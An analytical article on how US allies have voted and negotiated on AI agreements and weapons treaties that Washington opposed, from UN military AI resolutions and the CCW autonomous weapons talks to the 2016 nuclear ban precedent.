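# Whether allied states join AI agreements that their security partner opposes

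## What an allied state can choose when its protector opposes talks

An allied state relies on a stronger state, its protector, for part of its defence. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, as do most European countries through NATO, and other states rely on looser guarantees or close military cooperation. Sometimes a protector opposes an international negotiation that an allied state would otherwise join, and the allied state must decide whether to take part. Governments have faced this decision over nuclear weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and the International Criminal Court.

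Allied states have begun to face this choice over artificial intelligence. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution that opened informal talks on military AI, and in June 2026 it stayed away from the talks, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, sponsored the resolution.

The subject includes military AI, but the harder case is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies in a few countries build. As of November 2026, no government had publicly opened negotiations on a binding multilateral treaty devoted to frontier AI. Evidence about how allied states would behave therefore comes from older treaties, mostly about weapons, and from weaker texts about AI. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what a state commits to at each stage of treaty-making,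 which is often less than people suppose.

### From mandate to membership

A multilateral treaty usually starts with a mandate vote, often in the UN General Assembly, which opens negotiations and sets their aim. An allied state can sponsor the resolution, vote for it, vote against it or abstain. None of these choices legally obliges the state to negotiate or to join the resulting treaty, but each is on the public record, so the protector can see it right away.

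The preparatory stage follows, with working groups, expert meetings and organisational sessions that sometimes go on for years. The talks on autonomous weapons, which once activated can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, have been at this stage for more than a decade. Delegates comment on a "rolling text" that the chair keeps updating. Much of the argument sounds technical. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a dispute over whether the definition should require a weapon to perform all three functions. Japan, India and Singapore wanted all three. Britain and New Zealand, among others, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the talks too far. The choice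 affects which weapons a future treaty could cover, and American allies argued on both sides.

Attending such meetings doesn't commit a state to anything. Its delegates can propose language, argue for the protector's position, or just observe. An allied state can also use the meetings to push for negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, including Germany, Italy and Norway, in which they declared themselves ready to move to negotiations but left open whether the outcome should be legally binding.

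During the treaty negotiation itself, an allied state can ask for exemptions that its alliance needs, such as an interoperability clause, which lets members of the treaty continue military cooperation with states outside it. The state can still leave the talks, or stay to the end and reject the final text. The pressure to accept is political, because a government that has won concessions may find it awkward to reject the text afterwards.

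States fix a treaty's wording by adopting its text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting unless it chooses another rule. A state's vote on adoption neither obliges it to sign nor stops it from joining later.

Signing a treaty usually carries only a little legal weight. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires signatories, even before they ratify, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Hungarian news site Portfolio explains this duty in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how much the duty rules out, and a state can end it by making clear that it does not intend to become a party.

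Most states consent to a treaty's full obligations by ratifying it, usually after a vote in parliament. The obligations start only once enough states have ratified the treaty for it to enter into force. Its members then meet to review how it works and may develop it further. A state outside the treaty can often attend these meetings as an observer, but it has no vote and the treaty does not bind it.

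### Four acts that people call non-participation

A state can vote against talks and still take part in them. Russia and the United States both voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, but Russia then attended the June 2026 exchanges, submitted a working paper and stated the terms on which it would accept a further process. An allied state could likewise vote no to satisfy its protector and then send a delegation.

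A state that stays away from talks gives up the chance to speak, but its reason for staying away matters. A boycott is a declared refusal to take part. The American absence in June 2026 came close to one, because Just Security found it consistent with Washington's stated argument that settling the future of AI at the UN is a gross violation of national sovereignty. Many absences have more ordinary explanations. Only 96 states took part in the UN's two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, and not all UN members keep a mission in Geneva, where the main talks take place. An unexplained absence is therefore weak evidence of outside pressure.

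A state can attend talks without joining an agreement. It can observe a meeting of treaty members, or take part in years of expert meetings while resisting a treaty, as the United States has done in the autonomous weapons talks. The United States argued there that human control and judgment offer useful guidance for complying with the law of war but are not existing legal requirements.

The last option is to negotiate an agreement but refuse to sign it, though outsiders can mistake delay for refusal. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated a convention on AI with the EU and 11 non-member countries, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed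 five non-European signatories in late October 2026: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. At least six of the 11 outside negotiators had not signed two years after the convention opened for signature. The count alone does not show whether those governments object to the convention or have only delayed signing.

### Abandonment and entrapment

An allied state choosing among these acts weighs two fears, which the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in a 1984 article on alliance politics. The first is abandonment, the fear that the protector will end the treaty, keep it but fail to help when the ally needs it, or withhold diplomatic support that the ally had counted on. The second is entrapment, the fear that the protector will drag the ally into a conflict over interests that the ally does not share, or shares only in part.

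Suppose a small country hosts its protector's air base, and the protector goes to war far away. If the government closes the runway to the bombers, it may fear that the protector won't help when a neighbour attacks. If it opens the runway, missiles may hit the country in a war its voters never wanted. Snyder argued that reducing one of these fears tends to increase the other, because loyalty makes the protector less likely to desert its ally but makes the ally more likely to be drawn into the protector's wars. He expected the fear of abandonment to weigh more when the ally depends heavily on its partner and the partner's commitment is vague.

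Snyder was writing about wars and crises. Applying entrapment to treaty talks means extending it to cover policies that the ally does not want, such as refusing to accept any international rules on AI. This seems reasonable, but it makes entrapment less dangerous than abandonment. Leaving talks with the protector rarely exposes a country to attack, whereas losing its protection could. If allied governments believed that a quarrel over a treaty might end their defence guarantee, nearly all of them would probably stay away. Some take part anyway, which suggests that they expect a penalty smaller than abandonment, or consider the agreement worth some risk.

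The weapons precedents also all differ from frontier AI in what the ally and the protector would give up. An ally that joins a weapons ban may have to change what its forces do alongside the protector's, or what the protector can store on its soil. Most allied states have no frontier AI developer, so a treaty on frontier AI would require them to give up much less of their own. The protector's losses would be more indirect. Allied governments might apply the treaty's rules to the protector's companies when they sell abroad, or to AI systems that the allies' armed forces use jointly with the protector's. The protector could mind that as much as losing a storage site, but the weapons cases do not show that it would.

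### Whether the protector can block what it does not attend

The forum's rules determine what an allied state can choose when its protector opposes talks. The UN General Assembly decides most questions by simple majority, so a great power's opposition counts as one vote. Other bodies, including the UN Disarmament Commission, work by consensus, which means any participating state can block a decision. In 2026 many states wanted the commission to draft recommendations on emerging technologies, but the United States opposed the agenda item, and the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

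The autonomous weapons talks also run by consensus because they are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 members. According to Just Security, many of the major military states want to keep the subject there because of the consensus rule.

Under a consensus rule, a state can block an agreement by objecting, but a state that boycotts the talks can't object unless it sends a delegate to the last session or persuades a friendly state to object on its behalf. A government that wants to block an agreement does better to attend throughout. Russia seems to reason this way. At the June 2026 exchanges, it said it could accept a dialogue on military AI if the process were inclusive, ran by consensus and engaged all the big powers.

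In a consensus forum that includes the protector, an ally risks little by attending, because the protector can block any text it dislikes. For the same reason, the ally has little hope of getting anything the protector would not have accepted anyway. In a forum that votes, a text can be adopted over the protector's objections, and each ally that takes part makes this more likely, so the protector has a reason to pressure its allies early. Even if the majority adopts a treaty, it cannot make the treaty binding on a state that never consents to it.

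Two decisions on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2026 show how much results can differ between forums. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. In November, the CCW's review conference agreed to a weaker mandate. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that around 100 states supported the move in Geneva, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The two totals are not directly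 comparable because many UN members do not belong to the CCW.

States that lose patience with the CCW can move the talks to another forum. Bruun and colleagues suggest the General Assembly or a process outside the UN, like those that produced the landmine and cluster munitions conventions. For now, most states still prefer the CCW. Sponsors of talks on military AI could instead offer a consensus rule to persuade the United States and Russia to attend, though this would give each of them a veto.

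### The AI agreements that exist

The table sets out the main multilateral texts and processes as they stood in October and November 2026.

| Agreement or process | What it does | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Requires members to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes for members, once in force; in late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force |
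| Declarations of the AI summits, from Bletchley Park (2023) onwards | State shared aims on AI | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Assess the evidence; give governments a place to discuss it | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | Promotes cooperation on AI and its governance | 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026; its announced aims include no specific limits on AI systems |
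| Autonomous weapons talks in the CCW | Develop an instrument by 2028 | Not yet; states have left its legal form open |

None of these is a binding arms control treaty for frontier AI. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue have no power to impose rules. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the Shanghai organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body, but creating an institution does not in itself restrict AI. The autonomous weapons talks may still produce a binding protocol, but it would cover weapons, regardless of who supplies their software.

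The Council of Europe convention comes closest to hard law. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Japan and Canada signed in February 2025. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and no one else had done so by late October. No EU country has signed in its own name.

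Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay. Domestic approval is slow, and entry into force would start a conference of the parties that could interpret the text and build shared expectations about compliance. The site also quotes the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law," a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories get credit for supporting it without having to change their domestic rules at once.

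The Council of Europe's AI convention would have only modest reach over frontier AI even if it were in force. It lets governments choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier systems. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, and the EU that it will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention also excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Because of these limits, and because Washington had signed the convention before Tokyo and London had to choose, their signatures are little evidence of what either would do if Washington opposed a treaty on the systems that matter most to it.

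Washington objects to the UN's role in particular, and it is still discussing AI with its main rival, China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. According to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

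After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one official's spoken account, and no published text supports it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The dialogue is bilateral, so if it ever produced limits on frontier AI, allied states would receive an agreement already settled by other governments, without having voted on a mandate or taken part in a preparatory stage.

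## How US allies have acted when Washington opposed AI agreements

The United States has refused, opposed or stayed away from AI texts and meetings at least nine times since February 2025. Nearly all its allies went ahead anyway on most of those occasions. The exceptions were Britain in Paris, Britain and France over nuclear command systems, Poland and Türkiye over autonomous weapons, and an uncertain number of hesitant governments at a military AI summit in Spain.

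### Two summit declarations

France hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Germany and most of NATO. The United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

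The British government gave different reasons. It said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about the harder questions of national security. It denied that it was following Washington, and it did sign separate Paris texts on sustainability and cybersecurity. By this account, Britain thought the statement did too little, whereas Washington feared that such statements led to too much regulation. But Britain also wanted good relations with the new American administration, and the events in Paris don't show which motive mattered more. Even if Britain was deferring to Washington then, it did not always do so. A year later it signed a military AI pledge that the United States refused to sign.

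The United States endorsed the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with Britain, China and more than 80 other countries, so no ally had to choose between signing and siding with Washington. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI, but this was compatible with the declaration, which rested on voluntary initiatives. Washington would apparently sign a declaration if it involved no international oversight, so allies can sometimes keep US support by weakening the text.

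### The scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, although 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

Ukraine's abstention stands out because few governments depend so heavily on American weapons and intelligence. It would fit the fear of abandonment, but it is a single vote, and in the same month Ukraine signed the military AI pledge that the United States had declined. If fear of losing American support influenced Ukraine, it affected only its position on the UN's role, which is what Washington objects to most.

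### When the United States changed sides on military AI

The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, so comparing the two votes gives a rough test of whether its allies follow its position. In 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee approved the first version by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The 2025 version passed the committee by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates this vote to 6 November, though Just Security places it in October. The American delegation explained its vote by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

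Support therefore rose by one vote in the year that Washington left. The full Assembly then adopted the text on 1 December by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every state that opposed it or abstained. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted no with the United States, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. None of the other 31 NATO members opposed the text or abstained, nor did Japan, South Korea or Australia. Each of those 34 allies must have voted yes or been one of just 16 UN members that missed the vote.

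Israel and Argentina, both close to Washington, neither opposed the 2024 version nor abstained on it, but in 2025 Israel voted no and Argentina abstained. The treaty allies kept their positions, even though the new version committed states to slightly more. The 2024 text asked for a report from the secretary-general, while the 2025 text also arranged a three-day meeting in Geneva and a written summary for the First Committee.

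The vote is an imperfect test of whether allies will go against Washington, because two of them, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored the resolution. Both had already worked on the subject for several years and would have been embarrassed to reverse course because Washington had changed its position. Their sponsorship could also give other allies political cover. A resolution from a country with no ties to the United States might have lost more allied votes.

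### Whether nuclear weapons make allies more cautious

Mexico proposed a narrower AI resolution in the same session, on nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to a country's leaders and their orders to its nuclear forces. In it, the Assembly demanded that states keep human control and oversight over those systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are gone.

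The First Committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates the committee vote to 6 November too, but that appears to be wrong. Japan's public broadcaster NHK reported the adoption on 1 November in *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025), and the committee had voted on several other nuclear drafts on 31 October. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Britain and France voted no alongside the United States, as did Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

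On a single morning, 167 states supported a text on military AI and only 118 supported one on AI in nuclear command. The UN's summary names the nine states that opposed the nuclear text but not the 44 that abstained, so the summary alone can't establish whether the difference came from American allies. At most four of the abstainers had also abstained on military AI. The other 40 or more had either supported the military AI text or missed that vote, and only 16 states missed it. At least 24 states therefore voted yes on military AI and abstained on nuclear command, though the totals don't identify them.

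Umbrella states, whose defence policy relies on an ally's nuclear weapons, seem the most likely to have abstained. NATO has 29 members without nuclear weapons of their own, and Japan, South Korea and Australia bring the total to 32. The number of them that abstained can't be calculated from the vote totals, but certainly none joined the United States in voting no, even on nuclear command.

The British and French votes are poor evidence of deference to Washington, because both countries have nuclear arsenals to protect. In 2022 both had publicly pledged with the United States to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals rather than to the principle.

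Roll calls on other nuclear drafts from the same session help to explain what makes allies cautious. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted on a proposal by Norway and Brazil for a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The United States and Russia voted no, but all 31 other NATO members, including Britain and France, voted yes, as did Japan, South Korea and Australia. The nuclear subject and American opposition were together not enough to stop any of these allies from supporting the proposal.

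In the same record, by contrast, no NATO member voted for a contested paragraph in a resolution about South-East Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone. Czechia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania joined the United States in voting no. Another 23 NATO members abstained, as did Japan, South Korea and Australia.

US allies are probably less willing to break with Washington over nuclear weapons, but mainly when a text affects the arsenal that protects them. Expert studies of verification do not affect American warheads, while the rules of a nuclear-weapon-free zone and demands about command systems come much closer to how a nuclear power operates its forces. In 2016, nearly all of NATO voted with Washington against opening talks on a nuclear ban, which also fits this pattern.

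The nuclear comparison may become more relevant to frontier AI. Allied governments do not yet rely on American frontier models for their defence as they do on American warheads. If their armed forces come to depend on those models, a treaty restricting them would be more like the nuclear texts, and the large majorities in favour of discussing military AI would be a poor guide to how allies would act.

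### Votes on autonomous weapons

Austria has sponsored a yearly UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons since 2023. The 2025 version passed the First Committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. It passed the full Assembly by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted no, and Poland and Türkiye abstained. No other NATO member voted no or abstained, and neither did Japan, South Korea or Australia.

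Poland and Türkiye may have been thinking of their own forces as much as of Washington. Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones, and Poland borders both Russia and Belarus. Their votes on cluster munitions also suggest this. The United States opposed the 2025 resolution on the cluster munitions convention too, and according to UN records, Poland and Türkiye abstained, along with Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. The other 23 NATO allies voted yes. Most of the eight abstainers are near Russia and have their own military reasons to avoid ruling out the weapons. South Korea, which faces North Korea across a fortified border, also abstained.

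In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The year before, the Assembly had only asked the CCW's members to finish a set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* gives the vote of 29 October as 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted no with the United States. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained, and Poland and Türkiye may have too.

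No other NATO member voted no, and support in the committee grew by seven votes even though the text had become more demanding. Of all the AI votes, this one came closest to a mandate vote on a treaty that the United States opposed. But the General Assembly could only urge the CCW's members to act, and every state voting knew that Washington could block the next step in Geneva.

### Military AI talks without the United States

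Some US allies also run their own summits on military AI. The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which have met in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026), all in allied countries. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the modest documents from the first two summits. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed that summit's document, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. The United States and China declined.

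The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The report did not list Japan or Australia among the major signatories. The pledge's 20 principles are still not legally binding. Signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and agreed to share information about national oversight where security allows. They also committed to risk assessments, robust testing and training for people who operate military AI.

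Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Reuters report is the only source on these cases in which participants directly link hesitation to the state of the alliance. The speakers were anonymous and named no countries, so it is unclear whether the hesitant governments were American allies. Those governments may have feared offending Washington or wanted to wait until relations were clearer.

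Two other explanations do not depend on American pressure. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

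Endorsements fell from about 60 to 35, but the American position and the content of the document changed at the same summit, so the fall doesn't show how much the American position mattered. By contrast, 167 states had voted two months earlier for a UN meeting to discuss military AI. The A Coruña pledge may have drawn less support because it was more demanding. Its signatories accepted principles for their own armed forces, while the UN resolution mostly arranged further discussion. The United States has also been less hostile to these summits than to a UN role in AI, as Just Security notes, so an ally defied Washington less by signing the pledge than by voting for the UN resolution.

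The United States did not attend the UN meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to the UN disarmament office, UNODA, the meeting's mandate was to share views on the secretary-general's report and on possible next steps. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge. Russia rejected any binding measure. Participants did not agree on a response but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

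South Korea used the meeting to keep the process going. Its ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments spend the following months working out steps for the General Assembly to consider in the autumn. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process and that many favoured a working group open to all members. China also wanted one, and used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. Allied governments that attended therefore discussed military AI with the two main US rivals while the United States was absent.

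The Dutch and South Korean sponsors also had a scheduling problem. The First Committee would meet in October, before the CCW decided in Geneva in November what to do about autonomous weapons, and many governments wanted to know that decision before committing to a second process. If an ally was slow to back a new working group on military AI, the timing could be the reason, rather than fear of Washington.

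### The autonomous weapons conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. The group of government experts had already agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, but had not decided whether it should be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The United States took part in those talks, so its disagreement with most of its allies was about the next step.

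Khaama Press reports that before the conference, seven states proposed opening treaty negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Belgium was the only NATO member among them. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some systems and regulate others. Treaty supporters wanted three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days.

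The CCW works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel was enough to stop the plan. Campaigners mostly blamed Russia for obstruction. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week. Delegates reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

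Much of the compromise depended on replacing the verb "negotiate", which the conference president said some delegations refused to accept. The participants settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, while Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the word as "elaborate". Either way, the government experts may recommend a binding protocol when their two years end, but the CCW's members would have to accept it by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block it in 2028.

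The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Texas Public Radio also quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International, who said that governments were delaying a decision. Both descriptions are fair. The compromise let the allies support further work on an instrument while putting off the difficult choice of whether to join a treaty that the United States rejected.

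Belgium took a clearer position than most NATO members but risked little. A proposal that needs consensus cannot succeed if the United States opposes it, so Belgium could propose a treaty without soon having to sign one. Ukraine was also among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This put Ukraine at odds with Russia, which may have mattered more to it than any difference with the United States.

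The best evidence of the other NATO members' positions is the September 2025 statement in which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate. Seventeen of the signatories listed in Bruun and colleagues belong to NATO, including France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Spain. Britain, Canada, Poland, Türkiye and the three Baltic states did not sign. The Netherlands did not sign either, perhaps because a Dutch diplomat was chairing the talks. Japan, South Korea and Australia also did not sign.

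Many European allies differ from Washington over whether to negotiate, but would probably ask for flexible terms once negotiations began. In August 2025 eleven NATO members, among them France, Germany and the Netherlands, submitted a joint paper on the human role in using force. Bruun and colleagues cite it as an example of the view that the human involvement the law of war requires depends on the circumstances in which a weapon is used. Other states argue that the law requires "meaningful human control", which implies constant decision-making by a person.

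### The record in one table

The UN rows give full Assembly results unless they name the First Committee. "No opposition" means no state in the column voted no or abstained, though some may have missed the vote.

| Forum and date | United States | Other NATO members | Japan, South Korea and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Britain did not sign; most others did | All three signed |
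| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Voted no | No opposition; the Netherlands sponsored it | No opposition; South Korea sponsored it |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Voted no | Britain and France voted no; no others did | None voted no; abstentions unclear |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Voted no | Poland and Türkiye abstained | No opposition |
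| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands among the signatories | South Korea signed; Japan and Australia not named among major signatories |
| UN vote on the scientific panel's members, February 2026 | Voted no | No opposition | No opposition |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed it | No test, because Washington took part | No test |
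| UN exchanges on military AI, Geneva, June 2026 | Stayed away | The Netherlands had co-sponsored the meeting | South Korea proposed next steps |
| First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Voted no | None voted no; abstentions unclear | None voted no; abstentions unclear |
| CCW review conference, November 2026 | Opposed binding rules | Belgium co-proposed treaty negotiations; all could accept the compromise | All could accept the compromise |

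### What it cost to disagree

Allied governments could take nearly every step described here without changing a law, a weapon or a budget. The UN resolutions and summit documents are not binding, and even the Geneva compromise only obliges governments to keep talking. It is not surprising that so many allies agreed, since agreeing required so little of them.

Washington's votes may also have carried less weight than it seems. The United States opposed a wide range of disarmament texts in 2025, some of them hardly threatening. For example, South Korea sponsored a resolution on young people and disarmament, and UN records show that the United States cast the only vote against one of its paragraphs, with 157 in favor. An ally that refused to follow Washington on every such text would soon get used to disagreeing. A roll call also doesn't show whether American diplomats had asked anyone to vote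 with them. If they hadn't, the allies were only ignoring a preference, which is easier than resisting pressure.

The subject matter of these agreements also makes it harder to predict from them how allies would act over frontier AI. Only the Paris and New Delhi declarations and the scientific panel dealt mainly with civilian AI, and the United States accepted one of those three. None required a frontier developer to limit a model or open its systems to inspectors. A treaty that did so would affect some of America's most valuable companies, giving Washington much stronger reasons to press its allies.

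Still, votes that carry little risk provide some evidence. If allied governments had feared that they might lose American protection over any public disagreement about AI, they would have abstained, which was even less risky. Hardly any abstained on military AI or the scientific panel. They were willing to disagree with Washington on the record, at least when nothing more was at stake.

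## The case for staying away with the protector

Allied governments had more to lose in October 2016, when the UN voted on whether to negotiate a ban on the nuclear weapons that protect many of them. Nearly all American allies voted no, and they stayed away when the talks opened the following March. Their reasons are the fullest case that governments have made for staying out of a negotiation their protector opposes. They argued mainly that an ally is safe only while its adversaries believe the alliance will act together, and that a seat at talks whose result the ally cannot accept is worth very little by comparison.

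### What Washington asked for

On 27 October 2016 the General Assembly's First Committee voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to start negotiations in 2017 on a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016) lists six states behind the resolution: Mexico, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Nigeria and South Africa. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and Israel voted no, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted yes. Of NATO's 28 members at the time, 27 voted no and the Netherlands abstained. Sweden, which worked closely with NATO but had not yet joined it, voted yes.

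Ten days before the vote, the US mission to NATO had circulated a "non-paper", an informal, unsigned document that diplomats use to set out a position. The mission asked allies and partners to vote no, "not to merely abstain", and to "refrain from joining" any talks that began anyway, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2016).

American officials publicly argued mainly that a ban would achieve nothing and would distract from practical steps, but in the paper they argued that it could seriously damage joint defence. *Under Pressure* (Peace and Health Blog, 2016), by Xanthe Hall of ICAN's German branch, quotes the paper at length. A UN working group had listed 21 elements that a treaty might contain. Washington claimed that at least nine would directly affect its ability to protect allies in Europe and Asia, and those allies' ability to operate alongside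 American forces.

Some of these effects concerned routine military practice. A ban on helping or encouraging nuclear activities could stop an ally's officers from taking part in nuclear planning or training. The US Navy neither confirms nor denies that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, and Washington expected a ban to make that policy impossible. It also expected to be unable to fly nuclear-capable aircraft on "assurance missions", which are meant to show allies and their enemies that American protection is real.

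Washington also worried about decisions inside NATO, which works by consensus. An ally that signed might believe that the treaty obliged it to block all nuclear cooperation, even if it had never hosted the weapons. Other allies might feel pressure to pull back too, which could "splinter Alliance consensus". Washington also warned that a ban could affect states outside it, and could do so before it entered into force, because signing creates a limited duty. A reader quotes this passage of the paper in a comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016).

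The Dutch peace organisation PAX replied in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) that the working group had only compiled every suggestion it received, so nobody should treat the list as a draft. This is a fair objection to the worst cases in the paper PAX was answering, and it weakens the case for staying away, because a state that dislikes nine items on a negotiable list has a reason to attend and argue against them. But the central item, the prohibition itself, was in the mandate and was not negotiable.

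Some governments withheld a yes vote even though they did not agree with the American reasoning. Hall reports that some states understood a yes vote might put relationships "under strain", and that at least seven states that had voted on every other resolution were absent for this one. Some governments privately admitted they did not want to endanger their NATO applications. Pressure probably played a part, but it is hard to tell how large a part from Hall's account, because she was campaigning for the ban and leaves most of these governments unnamed.

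### Norway's change of course

Norway helped start the movement it later opposed. In March 2013 it hosted the first intergovernmental conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, which concluded that no state or organisation could cope with the immediate aftermath of a detonation. Mexico and Austria hosted further conferences in 2014, and Austria used its conference to call for closing a "legal gap" on nuclear weapons. Norway abstained in 2015 when the General Assembly set up the working group, but took part in it and tried to build a consensus. When the majority recommended negotiating a ban, Norway voted against the mandate and then boycotted the talks.

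A change of government explains some of this. A centre-left government hosted the Oslo conference, and a Conservative-led one replaced it later in 2013. But Børge Brende, the foreign minister who defended the no vote, had urged the centre-left government to support a ban when he headed the Norwegian Red Cross, according to the Norwegian site News in English. Norway also didn't join the treaty when Labour returned to power in 2021. Progressive Hub's *Norway breaks with NATO, attending prohibition of nuclear weapons meeting* reports that the new government promised only to attend a treaty meeting as an observer. Holding office in a NATO country seems to have mattered at least as much as party.

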